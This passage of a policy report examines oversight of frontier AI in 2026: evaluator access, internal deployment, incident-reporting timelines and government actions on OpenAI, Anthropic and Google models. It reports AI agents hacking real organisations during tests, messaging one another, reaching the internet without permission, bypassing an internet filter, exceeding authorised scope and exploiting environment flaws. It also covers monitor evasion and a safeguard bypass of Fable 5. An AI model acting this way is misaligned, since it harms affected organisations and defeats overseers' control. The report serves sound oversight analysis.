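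Deeper access would help evaluators judge whether a developer's monitoring catches a model's misbehaviour, which METR expects to get harder. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked. But if a future model showed far fewer faults, METR would have to work out whether the model had improved or the monitoring had stopped catching them. METR says this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

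A law could also give evaluators more time. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days was enough because the test, Zero Energy, already existed. But even the 30 days in the June executive order and the American AI Security Act would be too short to design a test like it. A law would therefore need to fund the development of tests well before anyone knows which models they will be used on.

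Evaluators also need to be able to report everything they find. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A law could let developers remove trade secrets but not conclusions about risk, and could require that the full version go to a government agency.

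Results also have to be detailed enough to be useful. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that what companies report is often too vague to inform policy. At a minimum, a report should say which version of the model the evaluators tested, how many times they ran each test, what the results were at several spending levels, and how they treated refusals and cheating. Evaluators already have nearly all of this information, so reporting it would take little extra work.

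Cooling Tower also shows why Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to make developers justify their assumptions could work. A developer that cited Mythos Preview's first result as evidence of safety would have had to argue that models that fail the test can't attack industrial systems. Anyone who knew where the model got stuck could have rejected that argument.

### What needs better science

A law can require "adequate" elicitation, but it can't define when evaluators have done enough. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a model lacks an ability, to search for kinds of failure that nobody has imagined, or to convert a test score into a probability of harm. More money would speed up research on these problems but might not solve them. Until they are solved, a law that treats a passed test as proof of safety requires more than evaluators can deliver. It is much easier to justify a law that treats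 a failed test as a reason to act, provided someone has checked the result for cheating and errors in the set-up.

A government laboratory could measure how good evaluators are by training some models to have a hidden dangerous ability, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking evaluators to pick them out. UK AISI has run a related exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting models that do badly on purpose. In the earlier example, a test lost most of its value if it caught 30% of dangerous models instead of 80%. Twenty altered models would be enough to tell these rates apart, because evaluators would find about 6 at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. But planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be less conclusive than a bad one.

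Evaluators could also publish, with every test, a forecast of the most that anyone will get the model to do in the next six months, and then compare the forecast with what happens. In biology, someone would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more participants. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would take about 630 people, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

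If evaluators found most of the planted dangers and their forecasts proved accurate, it would be much easier to justify letting officials block or release models based on test results. If evaluators missed most of the dangers, Barnett and Thiergart would have a better case for limits on training that don't depend on tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have a better case for preparing society to withstand dangers that nobody found in time.

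## What governments can see before a model is released

Better tests would not remove the danger that a model poses before its release. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests and other research runs. In one case, the government concerned learned of the break-in 84 days later.

### Why internal use matters

Some internal uses matter much more than others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. It includes models that the public can also use, because a model may have far more access inside the company than outside it.

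A misaligned or tampered-with model with this access could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of later models. The next model could then have a hidden flaw before any outsider had tested either model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced publicly. Anthropic reported that the model made its staff about four times as productive on average, so those weeks may have contributed a lot to the company's later research.

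Internal models are also worth stealing. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney think these models may be well ahead of public ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that companies' current security probably couldn't keep out a determined nation-state.

Some dangerous models never reach a release test. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. Part of the problem arose in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work. An official would have needed access to training records to notice this at the time.

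### Who knew what, and when

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When a government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warnings in May, June and early July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI has given no date for its own contact | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, 55 days later | 10 September, 84 days later | Late September, from the prime minister |
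| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July, 85 to 114 days after the earliest | Unknown | 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the earliest |
| Three breaches by Google's Gemini | May | End of July, two to three months later | Unclear | 18 September, 110 to 140 days later |

Some figures are ranges because Anthropic and Google have given only the month. The Medicare figure is measured from the American date of the breach, and the gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

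OpenAI had the most warning. Its technical report on the incident says that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of a software service. OpenAI shut the service down, told its maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

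Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported it to law enforcement and published what it knew on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

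The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It then took 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

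Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. The company began searching its records on 23 July and found all three breaches by the next day. It notified Irregular, the evaluation company involved, and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic reported the breaches quickly after finding them, but they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

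Google didn't know either until Irregular, which had also run the tests on Gemini, told it at the end of July. Google then chose not to tell the public. It confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, and said they hadn't needed public disclosure because the model hadn't damaged the companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google did make sure the three companies knew. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that Google "notified authorities", but doesn't say which ones or when.

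No government discovered any of these four incidents. Hugging Face detected its own, OpenAI and Anthropic found theirs by reviewing old records, and Irregular told Google. The four are a small sample of the total. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

One public disclosure led to most of the others. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while checking past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Irregular contacted Google in the same period. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

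### What a reporting duty would have changed

None of the laws in force clearly required a report. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion for deceptive models covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. But a developer that didn't want to report the attack could plausibly have argued that the law didn't require it to.

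The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. The prototype was never on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so the duty might have applied through that model if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. Among the American proposals, the July version of the FRONTIER Act fits this case best because it defines an incident more broadly.

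The table applies New York's 72-hour deadline and California's normal 15-day deadline to all four incidents, as if a law had covered them and the deadline had started when the developer recognised what had happened.

| Incident | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days | Gain over what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August | None, because OpenAI published on 21 July |
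| Medicare portal | 15 August | 27 August | 26 or 14 days |
| Anthropic | 27 July | 8 August | Three days before publication, or none |
| Google | About 3 August | About 15 August | About 46 or 34 days before public confirmation |

A reporting deadline would have made the most difference where a company knew about a problem and waited to report it, but it would not have shortened the months before anyone noticed. In the Medicare case, an immediate report on 12 August would have removed only 29 of the 84 days.

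The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the loss of control it found inside its own network on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline running from the alert of 27 June would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Reporting rules therefore need to cover near misses and require companies to report them quickly.

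In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reports that developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The monitoring duty would be an improvement, since SB 53 can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. But under this narrow definition, OpenAI could have argued that its own warnings in June and July didn't count, because they mostly concerned its own network.

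Better monitoring seems to shorten the delay. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time. An unannounced drill would be a better check. With the agreement of a company's leaders, officials could have an agent contact a decoy server and measure how long the report took to reach them.

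### Where the reports go

A report also has to reach someone who can use it. OpenAI sent its email about Medicare to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff spent the next few days confirming the flaw, and rated the incident "low" impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. A law could prevent this by naming one office that must receive such reports and pass them on.

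Reports of international incidents are harder to route to the affected government. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, lets California send reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, so a report filed in California about an Australian portal might never have reached the Australian government.

Confidentiality can also keep developers from learning about each other's incidents. The public can't obtain the incident reports through a records request, and even legislators and the governor may see redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). There are good reasons for this, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. But a confidential report from OpenAI in July wouldn't have prompted Anthropic to search its own records. An agency that receives such a report should be able to send other developers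 an anonymised warning within days. The annual summaries that California will start publishing in 2027 are much too slow for this.

Officials can also demand documents after an incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A subpoena can force a company to disclose details it would prefer to withhold, but officials have to know about the incident first.

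### What developers should disclose about internal use

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues want developers to describe internal use regularly, under four headings: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and who makes the decisions. They accept that answering everything would be a burden, so they give priority to four questions:

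1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

It would have been useful to ask OpenAI the first question in June. An honest answer might have revealed that on-call staff could let a test continue without telling senior people that agents were misbehaving. The four don't include a list of recent incidents, but they probably should, given the events of 2026. Charnock and colleagues think such a list would help outsiders judge how common these problems are.

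Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to argue in writing that doing so is safe. The report could usually concentrate on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. The company would give regulators most of the details about threats posed by its own staff in confidence.

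Charnock and colleagues would require an update after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but used alone it can miss an entire period of internal use. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, and reports every 90 days. If the six weeks start at a random point in the cycle, the chance that no report falls due during them is 48 in 90, or about 53%. California's summaries, which are due every three months, have this weakness.

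Developers have some reasonable objections to disclosure. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research that a company is close to something important, and they might speed up in response. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general account and giving regulators or trusted evaluators a fuller one. This deals with most of the secrecy problem, but a company would still have a reason not to look too closely at its own systems.

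### What companies already publish

Companies already publish some of this, although they decide what to include. In examples listed by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, how staff can raise concerns, and how its researchers used its Codex coding agent to debug a training run. Anthropic has said it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model widely inside the company, and it published detailed test results for the model without releasing it. These accounts show that companies can discuss internal use without giving away much to competitors, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the safeguards are good enough.

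The companies differ more in how they handle bad news. Anthropic published its breaches within a week of finding them, even though the victims hadn't noticed. OpenAI published the Hugging Face incident a day after making the connection, but left the Australian government to announce the Medicare breach. It has since said it aims to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Google didn't disclose its incident until a newspaper raised it. Each company decides for itself what the public needs to know. Google's standard is whether the model did damage, which would leave most near misses undisclosed.

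OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face incident. They produced a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June, and the decision to resume testing after the alert of 5 July. Outsiders therefore still depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew beforehand.

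### What embedded evaluators would add

An evaluator embedded at OpenAI with access to its incident records could have seen the 27 June alert and asked why the test was still running. This is the strongest argument for embedding evaluators, because OpenAI already had the information but it had not reached the right people. An outsider whose only job is to look for such problems may also be less likely to treat an alert as routine.

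There is some direct evidence that greater access helps evaluators find problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A typical pre-release test allows far less time for examining a company's monitoring.

Embedded evaluators would have had much less chance of spotting Anthropic's breaches. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six involved breaches. An evaluator who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. Only an automated search was likely to find them, and a large search can be expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review. An embedded evaluator can ask for such a search and check that the company did it properly,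 which is probably more valuable than reading transcripts. To do this, evaluators need the power to set the questions, which METR and Redwood lacked in their review of OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators can also miss problems when tests happen elsewhere. Anthropic's and Google's breaches involved test environments that Irregular had built or was running, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open. An evaluator inside one company might not see the other's network. The same fault affected several developers, so someone able to compare their records would have had the best chance of noticing it. Government evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act could make that comparison if they worked in every large company and were free to share what they found.

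These cases also show that mandating more testing carries a risk. Most of the breaches happened during safety evaluations, which developers often run with the usual safeguards switched off. A law that requires dangerous tests earlier and more often should also require evaluators to contain those tests.

Even an evaluator who finds a problem may have no duty to tell a government. Anthropic's draft bill would create that duty only for imminent risks. Irregular's discovery about Gemini probably wouldn't have qualified, because the model had stopped by itself two months earlier. With a lower threshold for reporting to officials, separate from the one for blocking a model, a government would have learned of the case in early August.

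### What whistleblowers would add

People inside the company knew about an undisclosed breach for at least 29 days in the Medicare case and about seven weeks in Google's. An employee could have told an official during that time, but few people risk their careers over a disclosure they expect the company to make soon anyway.

The law might not have protected them. A security engineer who handled the Medicare incident might qualify under SB 53 because of the job, but would still have needed to believe the danger was specific and substantial. That may have been hard to believe of a breach that exposed statistics from a portal. Someone at an outside tester such as Irregular would have an even weaker claim, since the law protects a developer's employees. Extending it to contractors and evaluators would close an important gap, because Irregular's staff knew about the Gemini breaches before Google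 did.

In the one suggestive example, Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the resignation caused the disclosure, and Anthropic had already been reviewing its records for weeks.

Whistleblowers can't make up for poor monitoring. From April until late July, nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about its breaches, so nobody could have reported them.

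## Whether findings lead to action

A worrying result leads to action only if an evaluator notices the problem, someone understands how serious it is, and the news reaches a person who is able and willing to stop the work. OpenAI's alert of 27 June reached only on-call staff, who let the test continue. Mythos Preview's hacking results, by contrast, led Anthropic to restrict the model.

In 2026, companies acted on bad results more often than a pessimist might have expected, and the US government took dramatic action on one. But judging by what is public, the strongest action followed a result with weaker evidence behind it than some others had.

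### What companies did

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before others had it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. No law required Anthropic to do this. It probably helped that the finding was a list of real software flaws, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score.

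The restriction was brief, and in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted for a more limited group. The finding therefore led to stronger safeguards and a delay of about two months, which seems a reasonable response if the safeguards work.

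OpenAI acted after its agents had already done damage. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios describe a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) it was using to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Other coverage linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI agents probed US government websites.

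OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the year's best example of a test result stopping a release. No regulator ordered it, although OpenAI was under heavy outside scrutiny at the time. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether the shelving made anyone safer depends on whether the newer model passed the tests that the older one failed, and OpenAI is much better placed than anyone else to know.

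| What came to light | What followed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws | Anthropic limited it to selected partners | About two months, until a similar model with safeguards went on general release |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks, or until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| An OpenAI agent got past an internet filter | OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI set no end date |
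| GPT-6.1 Astra strayed outside its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI shelved the October release | A newer version came out in mid-November |
| Someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards | The US government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone | 19 days |

Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version of its safety policy, in force from 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

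The change is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But if every company adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. The change also shows that a threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it. California's SB 53 doesn't fix this, because it lets developers change their frameworks.

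Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping the pledge, and later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. So a company's written promises seem to be a poor guide to what it will do, which may be more or less than it promised. The harder test would be a pause long enough for a company to lose its place among the leaders, and none of the pauses in 2026 seems to have been that long.

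### What the government required of Anthropic

Anthropic received the export control directive on 12 June, days after Fable 5's launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance, so Americans lost access even though the directive didn't bar them. Mondaq describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

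The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none found a method that broadly defeated them. Officials may have had evidence they didn't share, but judging by the public record, a single demonstration influenced them more than all the earlier testing.

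A political dispute makes the decision harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Nothing public shows that this dispute caused the directive, but it is a good reason to want officials to explain their decisions in writing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, yet its president, Brad Carson, criticised the decision and said such powers need protection from "impulse and political favoritism".

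On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
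- tell the government about malicious activity

None of these promises shows that the bypass had stopped working. The promise about future models may prove the most important, because it gives officials some influence over later releases without a new law.

Export controls are also poorly suited to some of the dangers evaluators worry about. They restrict who may use a model, so a directive like this one wouldn't stop American staff from running a misaligned model inside the company.

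### Approval without a licence

OpenAI was soon in a similar position. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that, at the administration's request, the company limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

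Officials have described their role inconsistently. Lutnick said in June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In July a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases, and that the companies alone decide the timing and scope. But in the same CNBC report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding who could use the newest models. One person said companies would need explicit government approval for the partners in future early-access programmes. The White House would reportedly manage this through "Gold Eagle", its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

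The administration most likely expects developers to offer their models for testing and to get its approval for the list of early users. It hasn't publicly claimed a general power to forbid a release, but its requests may have nearly the same effect in practice. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and any company that saw Fable 5 go offline has a strong incentive to treat a request as an order.

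*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that nobody has publicly settled which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Companies also want to join the "trusted partner" programme, which gives them early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that its rules are unclear.

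The question about foreign governments matters most in Britain. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. This was the first time it had done so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

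The policy doesn't seem to be a complete ban, since UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But it could leave the institute with less time for testing. The public would lose more from this than the British government would, because UK AISI publishes many of its results, while CAISI has stopped publishing its own.

### The EU's unused powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers since August, but it doesn't appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a formal evaluation of a frontier model.

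Four months is a short time for the Commission. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined the company two years later. If an AI case opened in August 2026 took as long, it would end in August 2028, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The Commission may get faster results from private requests, which companies have reason to take seriously because they could be fined. But outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

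### Who would do the work

The American testing centre, CAISI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI, so the gap is large even on Sexton's figure of $15 million for CAISI. At the rate OpenAI reported in the autumn, its review of past test runs would cost as much in 20 days as CAISI gets in a year.

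UK AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission put the EU AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but many work on other parts of the AI Act or on supporting European AI, so the number who can evaluate a frontier model is much smaller.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This total is weak evidence of how thorough the assessments were, since a test can be as short as the four days UK AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

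By a rough calculation, CAISI could employ 40 people if it spent its whole budget on staff at $250,000 each. Five companies that each release a model every three or four months would produce 15 to 20 models a year. If each review took the 30 days that the June order allows, one or two would be under way at any time, with about 25 to 30 people for each. That might be enough for ordinary release tests if the computing power were free, but it would leave nobody to build new tests, study internal models or work inside the companies, which is the work that supporters of stronger oversight most want evaluators to do.

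CAISI's legal position is less secure than its budget, because Congress has never passed a law establishing it permanently and the administration can reorganise it at will. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

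Being closer to the president may bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people told the Associated Press. But it also makes it easier for the White House to suppress an inconvenient finding, and no statute protects the centre.

### What mines and aircraft show

Older industries show that even good information and legal power may not be enough. In April 2010 an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had issued about 500 citations and orders there the year before. The law allowed the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to put a mine with a pattern of serious violations under much stricter rules. Under those rules, inspectors would have had to order miners out of the affected area after each new serious violation.

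MSHA had hardly used the power. The Labor Department's inspector general titled its 2010 review *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority*. A computer error had also left Upper Big Branch off the list of mines due for a warning. The warning might not have prevented the explosion, but the case shows how a preset threshold can fail, since crossing it led only to a warning and nobody caught the mistake in the count.

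Aviation has a better record of acting on findings, partly because of a disaster that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

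The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1976 by setting up a confidential reporting system that NASA runs. Pilots, controllers and others report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. Only the FAA has the power to ground an aircraft, but NASA can tell it about hazards.

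The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, later used shared safety data to choose improvements. It reported that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though better equipment, training and binding rules contributed to the fall along with reporting. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report honestly, because a crash could kill them, and an AI company doesn't share the danger so directly. Protecting individual staff who report near misses would come closer to the aviation model than relying on the company alone.

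Even aviation regulators have failed to act on a clear warning. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued instructions for pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. The FAA had the power to ground the plane after the first crash, but no rule required it to do so in response to the estimate.

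### What makes a finding bind

A finding is most likely to change a decision if people have agreed beforehand what it will lead to. For example, a rule could say that a model which attacks out-of-scope targets in more than a set share of test runs may not run without extra containment. Someone other than the developer should have to approve any change to that threshold, or the company can do what Anthropic did in February. Evaluators should also be able to raise an alarm about a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, because the count may be wrong or the test out of date.

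Officials need authority too, but the Fable 5 case suggests that they can already act quickly when they want to. In that case, they lacked a standard of evidence and a duty to explain themselves. In September, UK AISI published much more detailed evidence about GPT-6 Astra but had no power to require anything of OpenAI. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would be worth having regardless of who asked for it.

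Independence protects an evaluator's findings from pressure before they reach an official. Private evaluators depend on developers, who can limit their access or stop using them, and CAISI's experience shows that a government evaluator can also be vulnerable to pressure. If CAISI did more of the testing itself, a fixed term for its director and a budget set by Congress would help with both problems.

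Publicity may have prompted the most action in 2026, because OpenAI's first pause came after the Hugging Face attack became public and Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which the government crashes into walls before sharing the data with the public. American carmakers certify their own cars and don't need approval for each new model, but buyers can see the crash-test results and the government can order a recall. Some AI findings are too dangerous to publish in full, but an agency could usually publish its conclusion and what the developer did about it.

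The easiest improvement would be to require developers to explain in writing how they responded whenever a result crosses a preset threshold. The developer would have to state within, say, ten days whether it had changed the model's training, internal use or release, and why. An agency could keep the full statement and publish a version without the confidential details. These records would help show how often findings lead to action, which is hard to judge now because people hear about the findings that led to a pause or a scandal but rarely about those that a company considered and set aside.

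After two or three years, researchers could count how often companies acted, how long they took and whether they were less willing to act when a rival was close behind. The case for blocking power would be much weaker if companies changed course after nearly every serious finding, even when that meant losing a lead, and much stronger if they mostly acted after the press or a victim had found out. The audits under the White House accord could provide an early test in 2027, if the public learns what the auditors found.

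## Open-weight and foreign models

A government can pause a model or demand better safeguards only while someone under its authority controls the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody controls the model. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which American regulators have little power over even before release.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Officials could find that equipment, though removing it later cost billions of dollars. Model files are harder to find because anyone can copy them without leaving a record.

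A government can still regulate businesses in its territory that host foreign models, for example by requiring them to monitor for misuse. These rules don't cover someone who runs a private copy.

### The last chance to intervene

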